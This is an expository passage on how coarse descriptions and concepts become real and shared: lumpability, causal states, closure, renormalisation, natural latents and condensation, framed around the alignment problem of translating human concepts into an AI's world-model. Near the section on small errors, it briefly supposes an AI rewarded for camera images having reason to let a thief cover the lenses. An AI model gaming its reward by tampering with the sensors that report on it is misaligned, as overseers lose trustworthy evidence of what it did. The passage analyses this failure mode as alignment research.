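
### Useful patterns and real objects

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, applies Dennett's idea to a sealed box of fluid a few centimetres across. One description gives the position and velocity of about 10²⁴ atoms, six numbers per atom. Another gives the fluid's density, pressure and temperature at each point. The atoms are mostly surrounded by empty space but the fluid is continuous, so Wallace doubts that the fluid is simply the sum of the atoms and regards it as a pattern in their behaviour. According to the principle he calls *Dennett's Criterion*, such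 a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful, especially for explanation and prediction.

But usefulness depends on who is predicting. A being that could track every atom would not need the concept of a fluid, and it would be odd if the existence of fluids depended on whether such beings exist. Wallace raises a related objection to his own criterion. A scientist who calls the useful patterns "real" does the same science as one who uses them without the label, so it is unclear what the label adds.

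Wallace's answer relies on the mathematical fact that certain large-scale quantities approximately obey their own equations, which do not involve individual atoms. Physicists can derive this from the laws that govern the atoms, and it is true whether or not anyone finds it useful. Usefulness still affects how people state the equations. They can treat density as basic and calculate mass from it, or do the reverse, without changing the physics.

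Wallace adds that it is hard to dismiss fluids as a convenient fiction without dismissing atoms too, since atoms are patterns in something deeper. Even the Standard Model, the best current theory of particles, is a large-scale approximation to a theory nobody has found yet.

This answer is more convincing than an appeal to usefulness because the equations do not depend on anyone's interests. It still needs an exact account of what it means for coarse quantities to have their own laws.

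### When states can be merged

Suppose a system is always in one of three states, *a*, *b* or *c*. It is a *Markov process*, meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Someone who cannot tell *a* from *b* merges them into a single state, A.

If *a* and *b* both have a 0.2 probability of moving to *c* at the next step, then A predicts its own future. Neither the system's history nor any finer detail can improve this forecast, and how often the system moves between *a* and *b* makes no difference.

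Now suppose that *b* moves to *c* with probability 0.4 instead. If *p* is the probability that a system in A is in *a*, its chance of moving to *c* is

0.2p + 0.4(1 − p).

This depends on *p*, which can vary while the system stays in A. Someone who can distinguish *a* from *b* will therefore make better forecasts than someone who sees only A.

The merged process also has memory, although the original did not. Suppose the system always leaves *c* immediately, is equally likely to go to *a* or *b*, and never moves directly between those two. When it first enters A, *p* is 0.5 and the chance of moving to *c* is 0.3. The longer it stays in A, the more likely it is to be in *a*, because *a* is harder to leave. The chance of moving to *c* falls to about 0.29 after one more step in A and 0.21 after ten. To predict the next step, anyone who sees only A and *c* has to keep track of how long the system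 has been in A.

A process is *lumpable* for a given grouping of its states if all the states in each group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. The gardener's state "tree alive" fails this condition because living trees are more likely to die in dry soil than in moist soil.

Real objects are unlikely to meet the condition exactly, but we can measure how badly a grouping fails. Suppose the system is equally likely to be in *a* or *b*, and moves to *c* with probability 0.2 from *a* and 0.4 from *b*. Learning which state it is in then provides about 0.035 bits of information about whether it will move to *c*. If the probabilities were 0.20 and 0.21, it would provide only about 0.0001 bits, and the two states could share a name for most purposes.

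### Macrostates and causal states

Lumpability tests a grouping that someone has already chosen. *What Is a Macrostate?*, by Shalizi and Moore, explains how to find one. Shalizi and Moore want to resolve an old dispute in physics about whether macrostates, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas, are facts about the world or only reflect what observers don't know. Macrostates can't be only a matter of ignorance, they note, because an ice cube doesn't melt when someone knows less about it. But physicists can successfully describe the same system at several levels, which would be hard to explain if macrostates were purely objective.

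Shalizi and Moore conclude that macrostates are partly subjective, because observers choose which measurable quantities they want to predict, and partly objective, because the system's dynamics determine the macrostates once that choice is made. The chosen quantities often fail to predict their own future. For example, the position of a ball moving at constant velocity does not determine where it will be next, but its position and velocity together do. Observers therefore refine their description until it forms a Markov process, and Shalizi and Moore define the macrostates as the coarsest refinement of the original measurements that does.

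To construct macrostates, they use *causal states*. Two histories of observations belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer might see in the future:

P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2).

Suppose someone records only whether an oak has leaves each summer and winter. In winter, a living oak and a dead one are both bare. An oak that had leaves last summer will probably have them again next summer, while one that was bare last summer is almost certainly dead and will stay bare. The two histories therefore belong to different causal states, even though the latest observation is the same. Once last summer's observation is known, whether the oak had leaves five summers ago makes little difference to the forecast, so histories that differ only in that earlier observation can share a causal state.

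An observer with no concept of life would therefore need something very like "alive" just to predict leaves. Latent variables carry the past information that still matters for the future, which helps explain why a world-model contains them.

Shalizi and Moore estimate how much information it takes to describe a cubic centimetre of argon. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. If the temperature, pressure and number of atoms are fixed, the only large-scale quantity that still varies is the internal energy, so specifying the macrostate takes just 33.3 bits. About 87% of that information helps to predict the energy a millisecond later. For the microstate, the share is only 50%, even over a nanosecond.

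In one definition, a coarse description *emerges* from a finer one if it is a coarse-graining of the finer one and a larger share of its information helps predict its own future. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) points out that using causal states increases this share only if they discard some of the information in the earlier description and what remains still predicts something.

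### Three kinds of closure

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) compares a self-contained level of description to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the details of the transistors that store them. The paper distinguishes three ways a coarse process can be self-contained, or *closed*.

A coarse process is *informationally closed* if its own past predicts its future as well as the complete microscopic past does. If X is the microscopic process and Z the coarse one, this means that

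I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

Microscopic histories can be grouped by the coarse futures they lead to, and so can coarse histories. A process is *causally closed* if the two groupings match, which means that every microscopic difference that affects the coarse future also shows up in the coarse history.

A coarse process is *computationally closed* if its causal states can be obtained by merging those of the microscopic process. A simplified version of the microscopic theory is then enough to describe the coarse level.

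Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the coarse state is a function of the present microstate, as temperature is, these two closures also imply computational closure. The reverse does not hold, for example, in a system with four states where 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. A coarse description merges 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of As and Bs looks like fair coin tosses.

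Earlier As and Bs don't help predict the next letter, so this sequence has a single causal state. Merging all the causal states of any process produces a single state, so the sequence is computationally closed. But someone who knows the microstate can predict the next letter with certainty, because 1 and 3 always lead to A, while 2 and 4 always lead to B. The coarse description therefore leaves out one bit of information at every step.

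One of their examples, a model of a gas in two connected chambers, is closed in all three senses. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and may move it to the other chamber. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion possible arrangements but only 41 possible values for the number of molecules on the left. If 30 are on the left and the chosen molecule always moves, the number on the left will fall by one with probability 75% and rise by one with probability 25%, no matter which 30 molecules they are.

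*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) links self-contained levels like this one to symmetry. In the gas, swapping two molecules leaves the rules unchanged, so arrangements that differ only by such swaps must have the same chance of leading to each possible count. The same reasoning applies to a tree, where it doesn't matter which of two identical water molecules is in a leaf and which is in a root.

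*Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, finds it unclear how the three closures relate to the idea that emergence involves something new. If the microscopic description leaves anything out, causal closure doesn't guarantee that someone could control the coarse process by setting coarse variables. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, because the number of causal states can be very large. Their examples are all models with known rules, and are much simpler than a tree.

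### Why microscopic detail drops out

*Renormalisation* gives physicists a more general explanation of why coarse descriptions can work so well. It is a method for calculating how the description of a system changes at larger and larger scales. Leo Kadanoff and Kenneth Wilson developed its modern form in the 1960s and 1970s.

Adding random numbers shows the basic idea. We start with a large collection of independent random numbers with an average of zero, add them in pairs, rescale the sums so that their spread stays the same, and repeat the process with the results. Each round divides the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, by √2. After 20 rounds, each number combines about a million of the originals, and the skewness is about a thousandth of what it was. Almost any initial distribution ends up close to a bell curve, so only its average and spread matter much at large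 scales.

In a magnet, neighbouring atoms influence one another, so the calculation is harder. Physicists divide the atoms into small blocks, replace each block with a single magnetic arrow, and work out how strongly the arrows affect one another. They then group the arrows into larger blocks and repeat the process. As they repeat this, most of the numbers that describe the original forces shrink towards zero, and only a few continue to matter.

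This explains why very different materials can behave alike. As a liquid and its vapour approach the temperature at which they become indistinguishable, the gap between their densities shrinks roughly as the 0.33 power of the remaining temperature difference. Certain magnets weaken in the same way as they approach the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. For these materials, physicists have the explanation that Fodor thought was missing.

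Rosas and colleagues similarly interpret a level's computational closure to mean that simplifying the microscopic theory gives the same result as building a new theory from coarse data alone.

Renormalisation also gives a reason to expect some definitions to survive new physics. Engineers can predict the flow of water without knowing what lies beneath the Standard Model, because whatever lies there affects the flow almost entirely through a few measurable quantities, such as density and viscosity. A goal that refers to such quantities would need little or no translation when physicists revise their fundamental theories.

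But unlike water, a tree is not a uniform material, and some of its microscopic details have large effects. A mutation in one cell of a bud can give a whole branch different fruit. Renormalisation explains why the positions of most molecules in the trunk do not matter, but it does not show that every molecular detail can be ignored.

### Many descriptions pass the test

McAllister, a philosopher of science, asks how anyone can tell which of the many patterns in a set of data correspond to something in the world. Closure, the requirement that a description predict its own future without help from finer details, rules out some of them. The category "is a tree or weighs an even number of grams" fails this requirement. A tree in this category will almost certainly still be in it an hour from now, but a puddle will have evaporated a little and may weigh an odd number of grams. Knowing whether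 the object is a tree or a puddle therefore helps predict whether it will stay in the category.

The category "tree" is not closed by itself either. A young oak is more likely than an old birch to be standing in fifty years, so knowing the species and age improves the forecast. A description that includes species, age, height, health and surroundings is closer to being closed. Closure therefore supports describing trees with a set of variables rather than only sorting things into trees and non-trees.

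Other descriptions pass the test too easily. Shalizi and Moore mention the trivial case of putting every possible state of the world into a single macrostate. The world is then certain to be in that macrostate tomorrow, but predicting this gives no information about the world. The full microstate also passes, and so does pure noise. If part of a system behaves like a series of fair coin tosses, nothing can predict its future, so its past predicts it as well as anything else could.

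A quantity that never changes also predicts its own future. Rosas and colleagues describe a ring of cells in which a cell will be on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Each cell that is on therefore counts three times in the next step, and since three is odd, an odd total stays odd and an even total stays even. Whether the number of cells that are on is odd or even predicts its own future perfectly, but it hardly resembles an object.

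Rosas and colleagues deal with some of these cases by comparing causal states rather than the coarse descriptions themselves. Noise has only one causal state, so it counts as equivalent to the trivial description. Two exact copies of a process count as one. The odd-or-even property has two causal states and remains. Several useful levels can also remain, as in their example of a walker wandering around a network of tightly connected communities. The walker's current community predicts which community comes next, and that community's size predicts the size of the next one. Both levels are closed, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them for a given goal.

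The choice of what to observe can matter even more for a goal. Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions", so the observer has to make this choice. As long as the thief's photograph covers the camera lens, the camera will record the same images as it would if the diamond were still there. An observer who wants to predict only the images will therefore put the two situations in the same causal state. Observers have a reason to separate them only if they also want to predict something else, such as what a visitor will find.

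Two perfectly closed descriptions of the same system may have nothing in common. Suppose the gas in the two chambers consists of 20 oxygen molecules and 20 nitrogen molecules. One observer counts the oxygen molecules on the left, and another counts the nitrogen molecules on the left. Each count predicts its own future as well as the full microstate could. But once the gas has settled down, one count gives no information about the other, so neither observer could translate a goal about oxygen into a goal about nitrogen.

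## Natural latents: when two models must share a concept

If one observer of a gas counts oxygen molecules and another counts nitrogen molecules, they cannot translate each other's goals, but two observers who both measure its temperature easily could. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most things people have words for, including trees and cars, are like temperature in that many different minds in the same environment will come to use roughly the same concepts for them.

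### Three claims in one hypothesis

In the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. The hypothesis starts with his claim that these summaries can be very short. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not the position of each hair, which has no effect that the mouse could predict. Wentworth argues that something like this must be true quite often, or science would not work as it does.

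A further claim is that different minds find the same summaries. Someone can work out both the speed and the temperature of a spinning gear by examining any small patch of it, but one mind might track the two separately while another tracks only their product. If minds mixed quantities freely like this, their concepts would blend into one another and two minds would rarely agree. The hypothesis therefore requires natural concepts to be fairly distinct, like separate items on a list.

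The last claim is that most human concepts are on that list, though a given mind may not have all of them yet. Someone who has never seen snow may have no concept of it, but can learn it from a few examples.

Children's ability to learn words is some evidence for the hypothesis. There are 2 to the power of 2^8,000,000 ways to sort all possible one-megabyte pictures into "dog" and "not dog". Each labelled picture rules out at most half of the remaining ways, so a child who started with all of them could never learn the word. Yet children learn words from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude in *Natural Latents* that children do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Because children and their parents have similar brains and senses, this is better evidence that humans share concepts with one another than that a very different mind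 would share them.

### Early attempts and their critics

One of Wentworth's early formal results was the *Telephone theorem*, named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player hears only the previous one, so information about the original message can be lost but never regained. The amount remaining can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. The theorem states that what each player could infer about the original message then stops changing from one player to the next.

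Suppose the message consists of a colour, which everyone repeats correctly, and a "yes" or "no", which each player gets wrong 10% of the time. After one whisper, the listener has 0.53 of the 1 bit of information about the "yes" or "no". After ten whispers, only 0.008 bits remain, but the colour is intact. The hope was that concepts such as "tree" summarise what survives, as the colour does, when information spreads through the world.

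Wentworth also tried defining natural concepts by *redundant information*, which is information stored in more than one place. To find it, one repeatedly replaces a variable with a random value that fits all the others. Whatever one can still learn about the original system after many replacements must have been stored redundantly. In a gear, for example, this process preserves the gear's speed but erases the exact motion of any one atom.

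In 2023, three AI safety researchers wrote out full proofs of some of these results and published a long critique. They pointed out that the Telephone theorem also applies when every player repeats everything perfectly, so it is not evidence that the surviving summary is short, although Wentworth had cited it as such. The theorem also concerns infinitely long chains, while everyday concepts matter at intermediate distances. For example, a gear's speed matters to someone in the same room, but to someone in another galaxy it is as irrelevant as the position of one of the gear's atoms.

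The critics also objected that the theory accounts for how much information a variable contains, but not for how hard that information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original, but is useless to anyone without the key. Two minds could therefore have the "same" concept by this standard, yet be unable to translate between their versions of it. Finally, they worried that nobody had run major experiments to test the hypothesis.

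Wentworth agreed with much of this. He admitted that he had been overexcited when he made the claim about short summaries, and that moving from infinite to finite systems was harder than he had expected. But he defended his informal style of proof, arguing that it is premature to make a theory rigorous before knowing the right definitions.

Another reviewer, who had independently come up with a similar research programme, was more critical. The reviewer's motivating example was predicting the speed of one gas particle in the distant future. Someone who knows the total energy of the gas can say how likely each speed is. A much more intelligent predictor could do no better unless it could simulate every particle, so even a superintelligence would find the concept of energy useful. The reviewer hoped for a similar account of windows and trees, but found that one of Wentworth's main theorems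 applied only to infinitely many variables, whereas the number of windows is finite.

### Two conditions on a latent variable

In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell avoid infinite limits. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about at least two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses.

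Suppose Alice and Bob know that a tree is equally likely to be an oak, a maple or a birch. X₁ is a leaf from its lowest branch and X₂ is a leaf from the top. Each leaf reveals the species, and each may have insect holes, which occur independently.

A latent variable Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).

The species mediates between the two leaves. If Bob knows that the tree is a maple, examining the lower leaf won't help him predict the upper one. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that would hold if mediation were exact. With two observables, this error is the information they still share after Λ is known, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).

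A latent variable is *redundant* if each observable alone is enough to determine it. The redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains after seeing only one of them, so a latent variable is redundant to within ε if

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε.

The species is redundant too, because either leaf reveals it. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Many variables meet only one of the two conditions. Whether a tree is an oak is redundant but doesn't mediate, because if the tree isn't an oak, a maple leaf at the bottom still predicts a maple leaf at the top. The tree's species together with the year someone planted it mediates but isn't redundant, because you can't tell the year from the leaves.

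### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

The central theorem is that any latent variable that mediates between the observables determines every latent variable that is redundant over them.

Suppose Bob's mediating variable had a value for which the tree was still equally likely to be an oak or a maple. Because the variable mediates, the leaves would be independent given that value, so there would be a 50% chance that one was from an oak and the other from a maple. But both leaves come from the same tree, so Bob's variable can't leave the species uncertain.

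The same reasoning works for any redundant variable. Each observable determines it on its own, so the value calculated from X₁ always equals the value calculated from X₂. Given the mediator, these two values are independent. Independent values always agree only if neither varies, so the mediator must determine the value.

If the conditions hold only approximately, knowing the mediator may leave some uncertainty about the redundant variable. This uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error.

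A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. This makes it the *smallest* mediator, with no information that other mediators lack. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant variable, which makes it the *largest* redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two contain the same information even if Alice labels the species with words and Bob labels them with numbers.

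Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this is why different minds might converge on natural latents. A mind with little memory has a reason to store the smallest summary of one thing that helps predict another, and a mind that can't rely on any single observation has a reason to track what it can confirm from several. They present this as an intuition, not as a theorem about what minds learn.

### When translation is guaranteed

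One direction of the translation theorem now follows. If Alice's latent variable is natural and Bob's mediates between the same observables, then Alice's is a function of Bob's. Bob may know far more about the tree than Alice does, but his variable must contain enough information to determine the species.

Conversely, *only* natural latents come with this guarantee. Alice's variable mediates by assumption, so we only need to show that it is redundant. Bob could use the lower leaf itself as his latent variable. It is a mediator because once the lower leaf is known, the upper leaf adds no information about it. Under the guarantee, Alice's variable is a function of any mediator Bob chooses, so the lower leaf must determine it. Bob could also have chosen the upper leaf, so the upper leaf must determine it too. Since either leaf alone determines Alice's variable, it is redundant.

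The assumption that Alice's variable mediates is necessary. Without it, her variable could be a constant, which is trivially a function of anything Bob might have but summarises nothing.

This second direction depends on a Bob who stores a leaf in full when a summary would be enough. Few real minds would do that, so a concept that isn't natural may still be translatable between real minds. The theorem rules out only a guarantee of translation between all possible minds.

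*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies these results to the pointers problem. If people's values depend on the latent variables in their world-models, natural latents offer a way to find counterparts of those variables in another agent's model, because simple conditions on one agent's variables have consequences for the other's. Wentworth and Lorell also think natural latents could help scientists who want their concepts to survive an ontology shift. Suppose an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory introduces variables that fully explain how those parts are related. Any natural latent of the old theory can then be calculated from the new variables. An agent with such a theory would not have to look for diamonds outside a simulated universe, as AIXI-atomic did.

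### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error terms with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

The bias mediates exactly, because the batches are independent once it is known. The majority side in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about it. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, for which the two batches may well have different majorities.

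According to the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 bits, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the majority side. Because the first batch determines the majority exactly, we can lower this bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating the remaining uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is correct but somewhat loose.

The majority side is not a natural latent because it doesn't mediate. A first batch with 900 heads predicts about 900 heads in the second batch, while a first batch with 550 heads does not, even though both have a heads majority. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the majority side accounts for less than 1 of them.

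The bias itself is a more promising candidate, but no finite number of flips determines all its decimal places. It has to be rounded to be redundant, and the result depends on how coarsely one rounds it:

| Latent variable | Redundancy error | Mediation error |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in 2 equal steps | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Bias in 10 equal steps | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Bias in 100 equal steps | 2.3 bits | almost 0 bits |

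A latent variable with few steps leaves out detail that both batches reveal, while one with many steps includes detail that a single batch isn't enough to determine. Larger batches don't remove this trade-off, because they also reveal finer detail about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between two halves of a long series of rolls, but under their definition the approximation can be quite rough.

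The trade-off disappears if the possible biases are far apart. Suppose the coin came from one of two machines, one making coins that land heads 30% of the time and the other 70%. A thousand flips show almost beyond doubt which machine made the coin, and knowing the machine makes the batches independent. The two conditions therefore suit differences of kind, such as that between an oak and a maple, better than differences of degree.

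### From a gas to a tree

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, one can estimate the temperature from any chunk that isn't too small. A cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, enough to determine the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees. Chaotic collisions wipe out other correlations between distant chunks, so those chunks are roughly independent once the temperature is known. Neighbouring chunks remain correlated because their molecules have just collided with one another.

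A natural latent can also link a system's states at different times. In a sealed box of gas, the total energy stays the same while collisions scramble almost everything else. Knowing the energy is therefore roughly as useful for predicting the gas's state much later as knowing its full present state.

Cars have natural latents of both sorts. The position and velocity of one door are enough to work out where the rest of the car is and how fast it is moving. The shape of the car is much the same from one day to the next. Infants seem to use something similar when they see the two ends of a rod move together, with its middle hidden, and take them to be one object.

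A tree is more complicated. Its genome is redundant, since nearly every living cell contains a copy. But the genome doesn't mediate between two branches, because a dry summer makes the leaves on both wilt. We can add the water supply to the latent variable, and perhaps the tree's age and any diseases it has. Each addition improves mediation but reduces redundancy if a single branch doesn't reveal the new information.

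The chunks also have to be the right size. A carbon atom in a tree could just as well be in a dog, so no single atom is enough to identify the tree. When a reader raised this objection about dogs, Wentworth replied that it was an active research topic. He would like a condition such as "most random selections of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog". The obvious version fails because information can be split so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it but one piece alone reveals nothing, as when several people each hold part of a password. Wentworth noted that such schemes need each piece to hold an enormous amount of information, so limiting the size of the pieces might solve the problem.

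For "tree" as a kind, rather than one particular tree, the observables are large groups of trees, and the latent variable consists of facts about trees in general. The groups have to be large because a single tree may be unusual, just as a dog may have three legs. But we can learn facts about firs from a group of other firs that we couldn't learn from any group of oaks. Groups of firs are therefore not independent of one another given only the facts common to all trees, and facts about firs are not redundant across all trees.

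One reader suggested handling this in layers. The general facts about firs would be a natural latent over groups of firs, and likewise for oaks. "Tree" would then be a natural latent over the species, summarising what fir facts and oak facts have in common. This would fit the evidence that people use both "oak" and "tree", but it has not been proved.

### Observables with nothing exact in common

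Some observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and if the two observables are independent given that common value.

The height of a tree and the thickness of its trunk usually fail this test. Suppose the two follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9. Each provides about 1.2 bits of information about the other, but no fact about the tree can be determined with certainty from each measurement separately. If the latent variable is empty, the mediation error is 1.2 bits. If it is the exact height, the thickness doesn't determine it, and the redundancy error is infinite. Much of what people know about the world consists of loose connections like this one.

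When a natural latent exists, one can sometimes construct it without guessing what it is. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* redraws each observable at random from the values that fit the others, and uses the redrawn values as the latent variable. The essay also points out that redundancy over two or three chunks is enough to check whether two agents' latents match.

Some of the later proofs contained errors. Earlier versions of the theory also allowed latent variables that the observables only partly determine. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that any such variable could be replaced by one that meets the stricter definition, but the proof had a fatal flaw, and they now list the question as open. Two other researchers then found an error in a related proof about redrawing a latent variable from a single observable.

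In October 2025, Lorell published a replacement for this second proof. It measures errors by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average. The redrawn variable satisfies one redundancy condition exactly, and its other errors are at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell was unsure whether the whole theory should adopt this measure. The translation theorem doesn't depend on the flawed proofs, but it measures errors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the new result can't be combined with it directly.

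### What Alice and Bob must agree on

The translation theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that approximate agreement isn't enough.

In a version of its counterexample, the observables are two strings of a million random bits each. Alice is almost certain that the strings are identical, and Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. The divergence between their predictions is then at most 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire string, while Bob's is empty. Longer strings widen the gap between their latents without limit, but the divergence still can't exceed 50 bits.

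It is unclear how often realistic agents would differ like this. A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubts that training two agents on somewhat different data would have this effect. In the example, a little evidence would largely resolve the disagreement. If Alice and Bob compared the first 100 digits of the strings and found them identical, Bob would become almost certain that Alice was right. The danger is greatest in situations that neither agent has observed, and a goal may have to apply in those too.

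*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* considers building the theory around a single true distribution that both agents try to match. Wentworth also mentions a version based on short computer programs, but a reader objected that it seems to require both agents to see the same data. The theorem doesn't tolerate approximate agreement, and this matters because a more capable AI will predict many things better than people do. If the theorem did, people and a superintelligence would have to share concepts wherever the superintelligence predicted only slightly better.

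Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a box. If the observables are the two positions, the side they are on is a natural latent. But physicists often describe such a pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. If the distance doesn't depend on which side they are on, these two observables are independent, and the only natural latent is the empty one.

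The 2023 critics used a similar example to argue that the theory depends on an arbitrary choice. Wentworth answered that physical influences travel locally, so it is natural to divide the world into regions of space and unnatural to combine variables from distant places. The critics replied that the midpoint of many particles combines such variables and is still reasonable to use.

Locality doesn't settle every choice. If two containers of gas push against a shared piston, their pressures become equal but their temperatures may not, so pressure is natural across the containers while temperature is natural only within each one. Different kinds of evidence from the same place can also make different concepts natural. Two ordinary chemical tests on a crystal will reveal that it is carbon but not whether it is carbon-14, whereas weighing two pieces of known size could reveal the isotope.

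The last assumption is that Bob's latent variables mediate. Some models don't have such variables, like the model of depression as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Even without them, anyone who sees one of the observables can calculate a natural latent directly from it. This shows that redundancy is a demanding condition, because a concept is natural only if a single part of the evidence is nearly enough to settle whether it applies. People often care about things that their evidence doesn't settle.

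### Small errors and rare disasters

An average error can be tiny even if the concept fails in the cases that matter. Suppose two cameras watch a diamond, and on one day in a thousand a thief has taken it and covered both lenses with photographs of it. The variable "the diamond is there" mediates exactly between the images, because both always show a diamond. Its redundancy error is about 0.011 bits, so it looks like an excellent natural latent.

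The theorem then guarantees that Bob's latent variables leave at most 0.023 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. But there are only 0.011 bits of uncertainty to begin with, so the guarantee holds even if Bob has no concept of diamonds. An AI that is rewarded for what the cameras show would have a reason to bring about a situation that barely affects the average. Adding an observable that the thief can't fake, such as the result of touching the diamond, would help, but someone would first have to realise that it was needed.

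### Which latent a word names

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It doesn't provide one or limit how hard the translation is to compute, so the critics' point about encrypted messages still applies. Bob's variables might determine the species of a tree through a calculation that would take longer than the age of the universe.

There may also be a great many natural latents. Grey dogs with three legs have things in common beyond what they share with other dogs, so they may have a natural latent of their own, as may many other groups. One reader asked which of these an AI would learn, since it couldn't learn them all. Another pointed out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is bad" may be one too. Finding a natural latent inside an AI would not show which of the two it was.

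Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge part of this difficulty. They suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words for those. The agents would still have the hard part left, which is learning which natural latent each word stands for. If Alice points at two leaves and says "maple", Bob has to work out whether the observables she has in mind are two leaves, two trees or two forests.

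## Condensation: storing information by the questions it answers

Bob could more easily work out what "maple" means if each of his concepts came with a list of the observations it was about. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), the AI alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat attaches such a list to every latent variable. His theory is about how to store information so that someone can answer many different questions while reading as little of it as possible.

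Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, studied the different problem of recording everything in as little space as possible. He proved that the average length of a record can't be less than its entropy. Modern codes come very close to this limit, but they mix all the information together, so retrieving a single fact usually requires decoding the whole file.

Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains Eisenstat's alternative with an imaginary information desk. The clerks have a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched, regardless of how much is stored or how much thinking the clerk does.

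Suppose visitors ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics, which both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained differential equations, a visitor who asked about both subjects would have to read the explanation twice. Putting the explanation in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects avoids this.

A shared notebook saves space only if visitors ask several questions at once. If they always asked one at a time, the clerks could write a short notebook for each answer. Demski finds the assumption that visitors ask several at once hard to justify except by the results that follow from it.

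### Four leaves from two trees

Eisenstat calls the variables that people ask about the *givens*, X₁ to Xₙ. Each set A of givens has a latent variable Y_A, tagged with exactly the members of A. Most of these latent variables are usually empty. The store must be complete, meaning that the latent variables tagged with a given are enough to determine it.

Suppose the givens are four leaves. Leaves 1 and 2 come from tree A, and leaves 3 and 4 from tree B. Each tree is equally likely to be an oak or a maple, and the summer was equally likely to be wet or dry. All the leaves wilted if it was dry. Each leaf also has a 50% chance of having an insect hole. These facts are independent, so each leaf contains 3 bits of information, but the four leaves together contain only 7.

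The best store has seven notebooks of 1 bit each. One records the summer and has all four leaves as tags. Another records the species of tree A, with leaves 1 and 2 as tags, and another does the same for tree B. The last four record the holes, one leaf each. Here is how many bits a clerk has to read with this store and two others:

| Question | Entropy of the answer | One notebook per leaf | One notebook for everything | Seven notebooks |
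|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Leaves 1 and 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Leaves 1 and 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| All four leaves | 7 | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Shannon's limit applies to each question separately, so answering a question takes at least as many bits, on average, as the entropy of its answer. The seven notebooks reach this limit for every question, while the single notebook reaches it only for the question about everything, which is the one ordinary compression is designed for.

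Adding up the notebooks' entropies gives what Eisenstat calls the *simple score*. This can overstate the cost, because one notebook may help to shorten another. Suppose that insects make holes in half the leaves in a dry summer and none in a wet one. Recording whether leaf 1 has a hole takes 0.81 bits on its own, but only 0.5 bits on average for someone who already knows what the summer was like. Any clerk who fetches the notebook on holes also fetches the one on the summer, so the lower figure is the relevant one. The *conditioned score* for a set B of givens is therefore

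score(B) = Σ H(Y_A | every Y_C whose tags include all of A and at least one more),

where the sum runs over every A that overlaps B. This score is never less than H(X_B), the entropy of the answer.

### What two good stores must have in common

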